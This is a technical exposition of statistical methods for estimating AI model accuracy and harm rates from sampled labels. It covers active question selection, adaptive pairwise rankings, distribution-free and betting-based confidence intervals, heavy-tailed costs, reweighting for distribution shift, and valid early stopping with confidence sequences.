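A lab that tests many versions of a model on the same questions can use the earlier results to choose questions for the next version. Wu and colleagues developed *Factorized Active Querying* (FAQ) to do this. FAQ estimates the new version's accuracy on the finite bank of questions.

FAQ starts with a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly, and the table may have many gaps. A *factor model* summarises it by giving each model a short list of numbers, u, for its abilities, and each question a list of the same length, v, for the abilities it requires. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

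p = σ(u · v)

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. A new model starts with the average abilities of the earlier ones.

At each step, FAQ scores every question in two ways. The first score is √[p(1 − p)], the typical size of the residual if the prediction is right, as in active inference. The second measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the new model's overall accuracy. FAQ can give more weight to the second score early in the test, which helps estimate the model's abilities, and later it relies on the first. It turns the combined scores into probabilities and mixes in a uniform component, for which 5% is a good default. It then draws a question, records the answer and updates u.

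The step contributes the term

φ = p̄ + (s − p) / (N × q)

where p̄ is the average prediction over the whole bank just before the draw, p is the prediction for the drawn question and s is 1 if the model answers correctly. Suppose the bank has 12,000 questions, p̄ is 62%, and FAQ draws a question with probability 1 in 15,000 and a predicted success rate of 80%. A correct answer gives a term of 0.62 + 0.2/0.8, or 0.87, and a wrong one gives 0.62 − 0.8/0.8, or −0.38. Individual terms can thus lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but each has the true accuracy as its mean given the past. The estimate is the average of the terms, and its standard error is σ̂/√n, with

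σ̂² = average of [ (s − p)/(N × q) ]² − average of (a − p̄)²

Here a is the average of s/(N × q) over all steps, which is an estimate of accuracy that ignores the predictions.

The factor model affects the width of the interval but not its validity in large samples, because the probabilities cancel whether the predictions are good or bad. This requires FAQ to draw questions with replacement. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already asked but kept the same formulas, the recorded probabilities no longer matched the actual ones, and coverage fell well below 95% with moderate or large numbers of questions.

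The tests of FAQ used results from about 4,400 models on a public leaderboard. The older half served as history, and the newer half, about 2,200 models, served as new models to evaluate. The two test suites were MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, and a combination of five benchmarks, with about 9,600 questions. The tests ran the procedure with 100 random seeds for each new model and used between 2.5% and 25% of the questions.

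With a complete history, FAQ's effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest sample sizes, and did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. The gain depended on how well the history predicted the new model's results. On the second suite, with 7.5% of the questions, the effective sample size was 5.4 times that of uniform sampling for the quarter of models with the best initial predictions and 2.6 times for the quarter with the worst.

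These gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues describe uniform sampling as a special case of a Horvitz-Thompson estimator that selects each question independently and divides by the planned number of questions. That estimator's variance is 1/(1 − accuracy) times that of a plain average over a fixed number of random questions. If they used it as the baseline, then for a model with 50% accuracy, the plain average would itself show a gain of 2, and FAQ's gain over the plain average would be only 2 to 2.5. FAQ's comparison with the best alternative method doesn't depend on the uniform baseline. FAQ had 1.8 to 2.4 times that method's effective sample size, even though Wu and colleagues picked the method after seeing the results.

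FAQ helps much less on a new benchmark. For the science benchmark GPQA, Wu and colleagues fitted the factor model without any GPQA results and took each question's numbers from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording. The gain over uniform sampling with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator was at most 1.32 times. For a model with 30% accuracy, a plain average would itself show a gain of 1.4 times over that baseline, so FAQ's benefit could be zero. They also tuned FAQ's settings on 443 other models that they assumed could answer GPQA questions. A team with a new benchmark may not have such models.

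### Adaptive tests based on item response theory

Some school and university exams already choose each question according to the candidate's previous answers. They rely on *item response theory*, which models the chance of a correct answer as

p = σ( d × (ability − difficulty) )

where d, the question's *discrimination*, describes how sharply the chance rises with ability. The test estimates difficulty and discrimination from earlier candidates. After each answer it updates the ability estimate and typically asks the question that would be most informative at that level. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

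SE = 1 / √[ Σ d² × p(1 − p) ]

If the model is right, such a test can be very efficient, and it puts candidates who answered different questions on a common scale. But the standard error is calculated entirely from the fitted model, without using residuals, so it can stay small even when the model fits badly.

Suppose a bank contains equal numbers of mathematics and law questions, all with the same fitted difficulty and discrimination. A new AI model answers 90% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 10% of the law questions, so its true accuracy is 50%. If the test happens to include 80 mathematics questions and 20 law questions, the model gets about 74 right. Fitting a single ability with item response theory then gives a predicted accuracy of 74% on the whole bank, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 83%. Asking more questions in the same proportions would narrow the interval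 but leave it centred near 74%.

Weighting could correct this if the test had drawn the subjects at random with known probabilities of 80% and 20%. But a test that always picks the most informative question gives all the others a probability of zero, so the evaluator can't apply the correction. FAQ uses a similar model, but only to guide its choice of questions. Wu and colleagues note that when a method relies on a factor model for its uncertainty estimates, its guarantees hold only if the model is correct. They also found that most methods for evaluating language models on a fraction of a benchmark give only a point estimate of accuracy, and that almost none has a guarantee that holds without such a model.

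### Rankings from adaptively chosen pairs

The operator of a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena may want to use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models, because comparing evenly matched models is usually more informative than comparing a strong one with a weak one. The raw win rates then depend on the choice of opponents. Suppose model A beats B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time, an average of 60%. If three quarters of A's comparisons are against C because that match is closer, A's raw win rate is 50%.

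Leaderboards commonly adjust for the strength of opponents with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength and sets the chance that A beats B to σ(strength of A − strength of B). If this formula is correct, choosing pairs adaptively changes the precision of the estimated strengths but doesn't bias them in large samples. But suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, perhaps because voters notice different qualities in different pairs. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the three models get the same estimated strength. If 80% of the votes are on A against B, A comes first and B last, whereas B comes first if 80% are on B against C.

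The operator can remove this dependence by drawing each pair at random with a recorded probability and dividing each vote by that probability when fitting the strengths. The result estimates the ranking that would result from equal numbers of votes for every pair. The standard errors should come from the spread of the weighted votes, since the usual formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model is right. As with labels, every pair needs a reasonable chance of selection, or a few votes will dominate the ranking.

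Dropping models that do badly early on creates a further bias. Suppose a model has a true win rate of 50% and gets a second comparison only if it wins the first. Its observed win rate is 0% half the time and 75% on average otherwise, or 37.5% overall. Models that lose early by bad luck get no more comparisons that could raise their scores, so the scores of eliminated models are too low on average. An operator can save votes by comparing such models less often, but must still compare them sometimes to keep their scores on the leaderboard.

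## Which estimates hold when the distribution of scores is unknown?

Most of the intervals so far assume that the average of the scores, or of the weighted scores, is roughly normally distributed. An evaluator may not know enough about the scores to rely on this. Partial-credit scores lie between 0 and 1 but can have any distribution in that range, while costs, running times and losses may have no upper limit. If users send different prompts from those in the test, even a perfect interval for the test prompts may not contain the average score in real use.

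Some confidence intervals guarantee their coverage at any sample size if scores are bounded, but they are wider than intervals without this guarantee. No useful guarantee is possible for unbounded scores or for new prompts without information from outside the test.

### Hoeffding's interval

When scores are pass/fail, the pass rate determines their whole distribution, which is why the Clopper-Pearson interval can guarantee its coverage. With partial credit, many distributions share the same average. For example, suppose reviewers rate the severity of each output from 0 to 1, and 99.8% of outputs get 0.02 while the rest get 1, so the true average is about 0.022. In 45% of samples of 400 outputs, every score is 0.02, so the normal interval is [0.02, 0.02] and misses the true average.

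*Hoeffding's interval* requires only that the scores are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give it as

s̄ ± √[ ln(2/α) / (2n) ]

where α is the permitted error rate, here 5%. With 400 labels the half-width is 6.8 percentage points, whatever the scores are. The normal interval in the opening example, where 6% of outputs are harmful, has a half-width of 2.3 points.

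Hoeffding's interval is almost three times as wide, partly because it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, when the variance at a rate of 6% is only 0.056. This widens the interval by a factor of 2.1. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality behind the formula overestimates how often an average falls far from its expected value.

In simulations, bounds can fail much less often than the rate they are set to allow. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, set several bounds to fail at most 5% of the time and applied them to 0/1 scores with an average of 25%. Hoeffding's bound failed about 0.2% of the time, Bernstein's bound, which uses the true variance, failed 0.6% of the time, and a sharper bound due to Bentkus failed 1.4% of the time.

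### The empirical Bernstein interval

Bernstein's bound is narrower when the variance is small, but evaluators don't know the true variance. An *empirical Bernstein interval* estimates it from the scores and adds a margin for the error in that estimate. The version by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, is one-sided. Applying it to both sides with half the error rate each gives

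s̄ ± ( √[ 2V ln(4/α) / n ] + 7 ln(4/α) / (3(n − 1)) )

where V is the sample variance. In the opening example, the first term is 3.5 points and the second is 2.6, for a total of 6.1. This is barely better than Hoeffding's 6.8.

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the first, so it matters less as the sample grows. With 10,000 labels and the same 6% rate, the interval's half-width is 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for Hoeffding's interval and 0.5 for the normal interval. It is wider than the normal interval partly because Maurer and Pontil's proof splits the allowed error probability equally between the average and the variance. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that this split makes the margin of a one-sided 95% bound about 11% larger than necessary in large samples.

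### Betting against a candidate average

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the true average. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. After each score X, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. A positive λ bets that the true average is above m, and a negative λ bets that it is below. The gambler may change λ in response to earlier scores but must choose it before seeing the next one. The size of λ also has a limit, so that the capital can never become negative.

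If m is the true average, X − m is zero on average, so the game is fair and the expected capital is 1 after any number of scores, whatever the betting strategy. By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of reaching 40. The evaluator therefore rules out every m for which the capital reaches 40. One gambler bets that the average is higher than m and another that it is lower. Each has an error rate of at most 2.5%, so the total error rate is at most 5%.

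Suppose the second gambler tests m = 10% in the opening example with a constant bet of λ = −0.5. Each harmless output multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.05, and each harmful one multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. If the true rate were 10%, the average factor would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, which is exactly 1. With 376 harmless and 24 harmful outputs, the capital grows to

1.05³⁷⁶ × 0.55²⁴ ≈ 54

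This is more than 40, so the interval excludes 10%. At m = 9% the capital reaches only about 7, so the interval includes 9%. Repeating the calculation for other values of m, and with λ = +0.5 for the lower limit, gives an interval from 3.1% to 9.8%.

The table compares this interval with the others for the opening example and for a partial-credit version in which 48 of the 400 outputs score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The average score is 6% in both cases.

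| 95% interval | 24 scores of 1 | 48 scores of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7% to 8.3% | 4.4% to 7.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.9% to 8.8% | not applicable |
| Betting, λ = ±0.5 | 3.1% to 9.8% | 3.6% to 8.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0% to 12.1% | 1.0% to 11.0% |
| Hoeffding | 0.0% to 12.8% | 0.0% to 12.8% |

For pass/fail scores, the Clopper-Pearson interval is simple and narrower than this betting interval. The betting interval is more useful for partial-credit scores. For the sample where all 400 severity scores were 0.02, it runs from 0.1% to 3.9% and contains the true average of 2.2%.

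### Better bets

A constant bet is easy to calculate, but a gambler who adjusts the bets can do better. For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a bet of about √[2 ln(2/α)/(nV)], where V is the variance estimated from the scores seen so far, so the gambler bets more when the scores vary less.

Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, noticed that this strategy doesn't adjust to the gambler's progress, so a gambler who has already reached the target can keep betting and lose the money again. Their strategy stops at the target and bets more aggressively when the gambler is far from it and few scores are left. They prove that adding this rule to Hoeffding's method never widens the interval. Evaluators might want the guarantee because, in one of the paper's simulations with small samples, the usual t-test interval was shorter than the STaR-Bets interval but had much lower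 coverage than claimed.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, choose each bet so that the betting capital behaves like the best test for normally distributed data. For independent scores from one distribution, the width of their interval approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows. Across nine simulated distributions, its width was within 0.81% of the normal width at a million scores. In smaller samples it was sometimes wider than Gaffke's interval, an older method that requires independent scores. A randomised version is narrower, but it uses a random threshold, so two analysts with the same data can report different intervals, which makes it awkward for a published safety claim.

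When the bets change over time, the interval also depends on the order of the scores. The evaluator should fix that order before seeing the scores, so that no one can try several orders and report the most favourable interval. For independent scores, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the capital over many random orders, though in their experience this neither helps nor hurts.

None of these intervals corrects for clusters. If the 400 outputs come from 40 templates, a template's first few scores can help predict the rest, so the bets behind a betting interval are no longer fair. If the templates are a random sample and count equally, the evaluator can use the 40 template averages as the data. Hoeffding's interval then has a half-width of 21.5 points.

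### The price under adaptive selection

Guarantees of this kind can require very wide intervals when the evaluator chooses items adaptively. Factorized Active Querying uses earlier models' results to choose questions, and its interval relies on a normal approximation. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple guaranteed bound, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, would instead give a half-width of about 1.57, or 157 percentage points, with 1,200 labels. Accuracy can only be between 0% and 100%, so an interval this wide doesn't narrow it down.

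The cause is the small selection probabilities. The method chooses questions uniformly only 5% of the time, so a question may have as little as a twentieth of its probability under uniform sampling. The difference between the model's result and the prediction for that question can then count 20 times. Azuma-Hoeffding allows for terms that are always as far as 20 from their centre, and its half-width is

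20 × √[ 2 ln(2/α) / n ]

which is 1.57 for 1,200 labels. Raising the uniform share to 50% would lower the largest weight to 2 and the half-width to 16 points. With the 5% share, reducing the half-width to 5 points would take about 1.2 million labels, far more than the 12,000 questions in the bank.

Wu and colleagues suggest that bounds that adapt to the variance might be tighter, but they don't develop one. The betting interval is a natural candidate because it doesn't require independent terms. It needs only that each term's expected value, given the past, equals the true accuracy, which the weighting ensures. A constant bet of 1/21 is small enough to keep the capital from going negative. If the 1,200 terms had a variance of 0.25 and none was extreme, the half-width would be about 7 points, compared with 2.8 for the normal interval. A few very large terms could make it much wider.

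### Scores without an upper limit

Every interval so far in this section uses the fact that no score exceeds 1. Suppose instead that an evaluator wants to estimate the average cost of running an AI agent, which has no known maximum, and 400 sampled runs cost $1 each. Every run may cost $1, or one run in 10,000 may get stuck in a loop and cost $1 million, which would make the average about $101. In the second case, 96% of samples of 400 runs would still look exactly like the one observed.

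A method with 95% coverage for both agents therefore has to include $101 in its interval when all 400 sampled runs cost $1. Otherwise it would cover the second agent's average at most 4% of the time. If the rare run costs $1 billion, the interval has to include $100,001. The same argument works however much the rare run costs, so the interval cannot have an upper limit.

This is an instance of a theorem Bahadur and Savage published in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if scores can be arbitrarily large in both directions, no method that is valid for every distribution with a finite average can give finite intervals. The construction with a rare, huge value also appears in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021). Costs can't be negative, so a valid lower limit is still possible.

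Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, since both agents in the example have one. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) notes that although the average can be estimated well for every distribution with a finite variance, no method gives finite intervals that are valid for all of them. The evaluator needs a stronger assumption. The usual choices, listed in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), are a known range, a known limit on the variance or a condition on how quickly large values become rare. *Can we have it all?* (2025) shows that suitable restrictions on the moments (averages of powers of the scores) are enough for an interval that is valid at every sample size and approaches the interval based on the normal distribution in large samples.

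The median avoids the problem because one extreme run barely affects it. With 400 independent runs, the interval from the 180th to the 221st smallest cost contains the median cost about 96% of the time, whatever the distribution. But someone setting a budget needs the average, because the total bill is the average multiplied by the number of runs.

### Median of means, Catoni and trimming

If the evaluator can justify an upper bound σ on the standard deviation of the scores, Chebyshev's inequality gives a valid confidence interval around the plain average. The interval's width is reasonable at 95% confidence but becomes very large at higher levels, because a single extreme score can move the average a long way. Several other estimators limit the influence of extreme scores.

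The *median of means* divides the scores at random into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the k averages. Chebyshev's inequality implies that each group's average has at most a 1/4 chance of being more than 2σ√(k/n) from the true mean. The median can be that far off only if more than half of the group averages are. With nine groups, the chance of this is at most 4.9%, which gives a 95% interval with a half-width of 6σ/√n. With 33 groups, the chance is below 0.1%.

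*Catoni's estimator* keeps all the scores together but reduces the influence of distant ones. It is the value θ for which

Σ ψ( a(X − θ) ) = 0, with ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x)

For a 95% interval, a is about √[2 ln(2/α)/(nσ²)], where α = 0.05. If there are 400 runs and σ is $10, a run that costs $10 more than θ counts as almost $10 more, and one that costs $1,000 more counts as about $344 more.

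The table gives the half-widths as multiples of σ/√n, using the large-sample value for Catoni's estimator.

| Method | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, normal approximation | 1.96 | 3.3 |
| Plain average, Chebyshev | 4.5 | 31.6 |
| Median of means | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Catoni | 2.7 | 3.9 |

At 95% confidence, the median of means is worse than Chebyshev's inequality applied to the plain average, and it is better only at much higher confidence levels. Catoni's estimator does well in both cases. However, *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that intervals based on this estimator require a known upper limit on the variance or another moment. An estimate of σ from the same runs cannot replace that limit, because it would be zero in the example with 400 costs of $1.

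If the variance is infinite, the estimates also improve more slowly with more data. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) proves that when moments are finite only up to order 1.5, the error of any estimator can shrink as slowly as one over the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error then takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. It is popular because it is simple and stable, but it can change the quantity being estimated. Suppose 99% of an agent's runs cost $1 and 1% cost $100, so the average is $1.99. Discarding the top and bottom 2% usually removes every expensive run and gives $1. A company that used this figure to budget for a million runs would set aside about half of what it needs. Trimming a smaller share as the sample grows can solve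 this problem in theory, but it doesn't help a team with one sample of 400.

The median of means has a similar weakness on these data. With 405 runs in nine groups, the estimate is exactly $1 in about 80% of samples, because most groups contain no expensive run. The estimate alone would mislead a reader, but the guarantee still holds because the interval, whose width is based on a σ of $9.85, extends to $3.94.

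A better solution is usually to limit the scores. If the evaluator stops every run at $50, the costs divided by 50 lie between 0 and 1, and the betting interval applies. The evaluator is then estimating the average cost under a $50 limit, which is also what a company with the same limit would pay. The evaluator should report how many runs reached the limit, because those runs might have cost far more without it.

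The same approach works for logarithmic loss, which has no maximum because a model can give the correct answer a probability close to zero. The mislabelled film reviews that spoiled one of Berrada and colleagues' active-testing experiments had very large logarithmic losses. Treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 limits the loss to 6.9. This again changes the estimand, so the evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the results.

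### From test prompts to real use

A confidence interval that is valid for the test can still be wrong about real use if users' prompts cover a different mix of topics. Suppose the 400 labels are split equally between chemistry and medicine and show the same harm rates as in the earlier example, 10% and 2%. The overall harm rate on the test is then 6%. If 10% of users' prompts are about chemistry and 90% are about medicine, the harm rate in real use is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%.

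In general, the evaluator multiplies each score by the ratio

w = share of such prompts in real use / share of such prompts in the test

and averages the results. Here w is 0.2 for chemistry and 1.8 for medicine. The standard error is 0.92 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 4.6% and doesn't contain the 6% measured on the test.

Reweighting relies on two assumptions. Within each topic, the model must be as likely to give a harmful answer in real use as in the test. This fails if, for example, real users ask about medicine differently from the test prompts. The test must also include every kind of prompt that users send. If 5% of real prompts are in Swahili and the test has none, reweighting cannot correct for the gap. The overall rate could then lie anywhere in a range 5 percentage points wide, even if the rate on all other prompts is known exactly.

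When there are more than a few topics, the evaluator usually has to estimate the ratio. One method trains a classifier to distinguish real prompts from test prompts. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a prompt a 75% chance of being real, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A few very large ratios can dominate the weighted estimate, in which case the effective sample size will be small. Systematic errors by the classifier cause a bias that the standard error doesn't include.

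### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust estimator* reduces the dependence on the ratio by also predicting the score f of each prompt:

estimate = average of f over real prompts + average of w(s − f) over test prompts

This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, with weights on the residuals. If the predictions are right, the residuals are zero on average and errors in the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second term removes the bias of the predictions. The bias of the whole estimate is the average over test prompts of

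(error in w) × (true expected score − f)

so it disappears if either factor is zero and is small if both are small.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that chemistry makes up 20% of real prompts, which gives weights of 0.4 for chemistry and 1.6 for medicine. Suppose the predicted harm rates are also wrong, at 8% for chemistry and 3% for medicine instead of 10% and 2%. The evaluator can apply these predictions to a sample of real prompts. On average, the weights alone give an estimate of 3.6%, the predictions alone give 3.5%, and the doubly robust method gives 3.1%, which is much closer to the true 2.8%.

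The method provides less protection than its name can suggest. Both parts were somewhat wrong here, and some bias remained. Large errors in both can make the estimate worse than one based on either part alone. As with prediction-powered inference, the evaluator should also fit the predictions on separate labels. Neither part helps if the same kind of prompt is more likely to cause harm in real use than in the test.

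### Bounds when only a limit on the ratio is known

An evaluator without access to real prompts can't estimate the ratio but may be willing to assume bounds on it. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than twice as common in real use as in the test, or less than half as common. In the worst case, all the prompts that cause harm are twice as common, so the 6% rate doubles to 12% and the harmless prompts become slightly rarer. In the best case, the prompts that cause harm are half as common and the rate falls to 3%.

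These bounds don't account for sampling error. To include it, we can halve the lower limit of the test's Clopper-Pearson interval (3.9% to 8.8%) and double the upper limit, which gives an interval from 1.9% to 17.6%. This interval covers the rate in real use at least 95% of the time if the limit on the ratio is correct and each kind of prompt is as likely to cause harm in real use as in the test.

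For partial-credit scores, the worst case depends on the highest scores. If the ratio can range from 0 to 10, real use could consist entirely of the worst tenth of the test. In the example with 48 scores of 0.5, the worst 40 outputs all score 0.5, so the average in real use could be as high as 50%. With 24 scores of 1, the worst 40 average 60%.

The limit on the ratio is the weak point of this method, because the test scores contain no evidence about it. A limit of 2 would have been wrong in the chemistry example, where chemistry prompts are five times as common in the test as in real use. Using the data to set a limit isn't always possible either. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) proves, for a related problem in which some values are missing, that an interval valid for every distribution within a given variance limit can't be much shorter when the scores are well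 behaved.

If the evaluator knows the topic shares but nothing else about real prompts, it makes sense to combine the two methods. Weighting by topic gives 2.8%. If prompts within each topic can still be up to twice or half as common in real use, the rate lies between 1.4% and 5.6%. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors widens this range to roughly 0.5% to 9.2%. This is much narrower than the range without the topic shares, 1.9% to 17.6%, and it rests on a more believable assumption.

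## May an evaluation stop as soon as the result looks clear?

Labels cost money, so an evaluator would like to stop labelling once the result looks clear. This isn't valid with an ordinary 95% interval, because its coverage holds only when the number of labels is fixed in advance. An evaluator can validly stop early by planning beforehand when to check the results, or by using an interval that holds at every sample size at once. Both methods give a wider interval for the same number of labels.

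### How repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a model passes exactly half of a very large set of tasks, and an evaluator tests the hypothesis that its pass rate is 50%. One test at the 5% level wrongly rejects this hypothesis 5% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the test as results come in and stops at the first significant one, every look adds another chance of wrongly rejecting it. The table gives the total chance of a wrong rejection for equally spaced looks, assuming the averages are normally distributed.

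| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited looks, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies with 100 looks each and found false positives in 37.6% of them.

The same figures apply to confidence intervals. If an evaluator checks the results ten times and computes a 95% interval each time, at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate in 19% of evaluations. A team that stops whenever the result suits it may well stop at an interval that misses.

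### Planned looks

*Group-sequential designs*, which are common in clinical trials, allow a fixed number of looks and use a stricter threshold at each. For five looks, Pocock's method replaces 1.96 standard errors with 2.41 at every look. The total rate of false alarms is then 5%, and in 95% of evaluations all five intervals contain the true value. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a threshold of 4.56 standard errors at the first look and lowers it to 2.04 by the fifth. If the evaluation runs to the end, its final interval is only 4% wider than an ordinary one.

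These thresholds are calculated for a planned number of looks. If a team finds nothing after the five it planned and buys another batch of labels to test again, it adds a sixth look that the calculation didn't include. Some designs let the timing of the looks change, but not in response to the results.

### Ville's inequality and confidence sequences

An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any moment can track the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against a hypothesis. If the capital starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, then by *Ville's inequality* the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Markov's inequality gives this bound only at a fixed sample size.

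To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. No stopping rule can raise the expected capital in such a game above 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability p, these cases contribute 20p to the expected capital. Therefore 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%.

The betting interval excludes every candidate average for which the gambler's capital has reached the threshold. By Ville's inequality, it excludes the true average at some point in at most 5% of evaluations, however long they last. An evaluator who recalculates the interval after every label therefore gets a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one contains the true average.

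The betting interval for 24 harmful outputs in 400, from 3.1% to 9.8%, already has this property, because its bet of 0.5 didn't depend on the planned number of labels. The table compares the betting interval with the normal interval, assuming that 6% of the labelled outputs are harmful at each sample size.

| Outputs labelled | Normal interval | Confidence sequence, bet of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 0.0% to 15.4% |
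| 400 | 3.7% to 8.3% | 3.1% to 9.8% |
| 1,600 | 4.8% to 7.2% | 4.4% to 8.5% |

A constant bet is a poor choice for long evaluations, because no number of labels would make this interval narrower than 4.9% to 8.0%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend bets that shrink as labels accumulate, roughly in proportion to 1/√(t log t) after t labels.

### A run against a limit of 10%

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. The gambler's capital is the usual example.

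Suppose the developer must show that fewer than 10% of outputs are harmful. The hypothesis to reject is that the rate is 10% or more. With the earlier bet of 0.5 against 10%, each harmless output multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each harmful one by 0.55. The game is fair if the true rate is 10% and unfavourable to the gambler if it is higher, so the capital is an e-process for the whole hypothesis. The developer can stop and reject at the 5% level when the capital reaches 20. One run might look like this:

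| Outputs labelled | Harmful so far | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 150 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 11 | 14.1 |
| 221 | 12 | 20.6 |

The developer stops after 221 labels. Reviewers must label the outputs in random order, because the bets would not be fair if they started with the easy topics. The guarantee covers only the choice of when to stop, not a choice among many subgroups of prompts.

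The observed rate at the stopping point is biased. This run ends at 5.4%. If the true rate is 6%, every run that stops before 300 labels ends with a rate below 6%, and the average reported rate over all runs would be about 5%. The developer should therefore report the confidence sequence at the stopping point, not an ordinary interval around 5.4%.

### What the freedom to stop costs

A confidence sequence is wider than an interval for a number of labels fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives a fixed interval with a half-width of 6.8 percentage points at 400 labels. The confidence sequence that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build from the same inequality has a half-width of 8.7 points at 400 labels and needs about 760 to reach 6.8. The ratio of the widths grows slowly, from about 1.3 at 400 labels to about 1.8 at 10,000, where the half-widths are 2.5 points for the confidence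 sequence and 1.4 for the fixed interval.

Confidence sequences also tend to be cautious. Patra and Jha's e-value procedure gave 2.2% false positives, well under the permitted 5%, while the repeated ordinary test gave 37.6%. Some of the gap between 2.2% and 5% reflects lost power, which makes the procedure more likely to miss a real difference.

Whether early stopping saves labels depends on how well the developer can guess the true rate beforehand. In the example with a limit of 10% and a true rate of 6%, half of all sequential runs stop by about 220 labels and two thirds by 300. A fixed test with 300 labels, which concludes that the rate is below 10% if at most 21 outputs are harmful, reaches that conclusion 80% of the time. A developer who expected a rate near 6% and could collect 300 labels should have used the fixed test. But if the true rate is 2%, the sequential run stops after about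 85 labels on average, and a developer who used the fixed test would have wasted most of the 300.

A fixed plan is also better when a program checks the answers, since stopping early then saves little. If labels arrive in a few large batches, a group-sequential design usually gives narrower intervals than a confidence sequence. Monitoring after every label is most useful when labels are expensive and nobody knows roughly what the result will be.

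### Sequential tests of one language model

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for a new model's accuracy on a fixed bank of questions. It predicts the new model's chance of answering each question correctly by applying the same factor model as Factorized Active Querying to earlier models' results.

They compare two constructions. The betting construction applies the gambler's rule to the weighted terms of Factorized Active Querying, each of which has a mean equal to the true accuracy. The other uses a *reverse information projection*. For each candidate accuracy m, it makes the smallest change to the predicted chances that brings their average to m. It then multiplies the capital by the old probability of the observed answer divided by the new one. If the predicted chance of a correct answer to a question is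 80% and the adjusted chance is 70%, a correct answer multiplies the capital by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a wrong one by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67.

When the predictions are exactly right, no valid method's log capital grows faster in expectation than the projection's. Inaccurate predictions hurt the projection more than the betting construction because they directly slow the growth of the projection's capital, while in the betting construction the weighted terms keep the right mean and prediction errors mainly add variance.

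Hsu and Shekhar tested four rules for choosing the next question. One draws questions uniformly. Another, a growth-oriented rule, chooses questions to rule out the harder-to-exclude end of the current interval as fast as possible. The other two mix the growth-oriented rule with uniform draws and with questions that would improve the predictions, one on a fixed schedule and the other in response to the data.

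The experiments used 500 questions and five kinds of simulated model, some similar to the earlier models and some not. The stopping time was the number of questions needed to make the interval narrower than a target width, which ranged from 5 to 15 points. The narrower targets are hard to reach with 500 questions. At 83% accuracy, even an ordinary interval with a fixed sample size would require about 870 uniform draws with replacement to reach a total width of 5 points.

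No rule stopped soonest on average for every kind of model. The simplest combination, uniform querying with the betting construction, was competitive for all five kinds. In a separate experiment in which the methods were given the true chances, betting took much longer to stop with the growth-oriented rule than with uniform querying.

The evidence is preliminary because each average for the five kinds of model comes from only 16 runs. The software also checks a grid of candidate accuracies instead of every value from 0 to 1, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut is not valid in general.

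### Why adaptive selection gains less here

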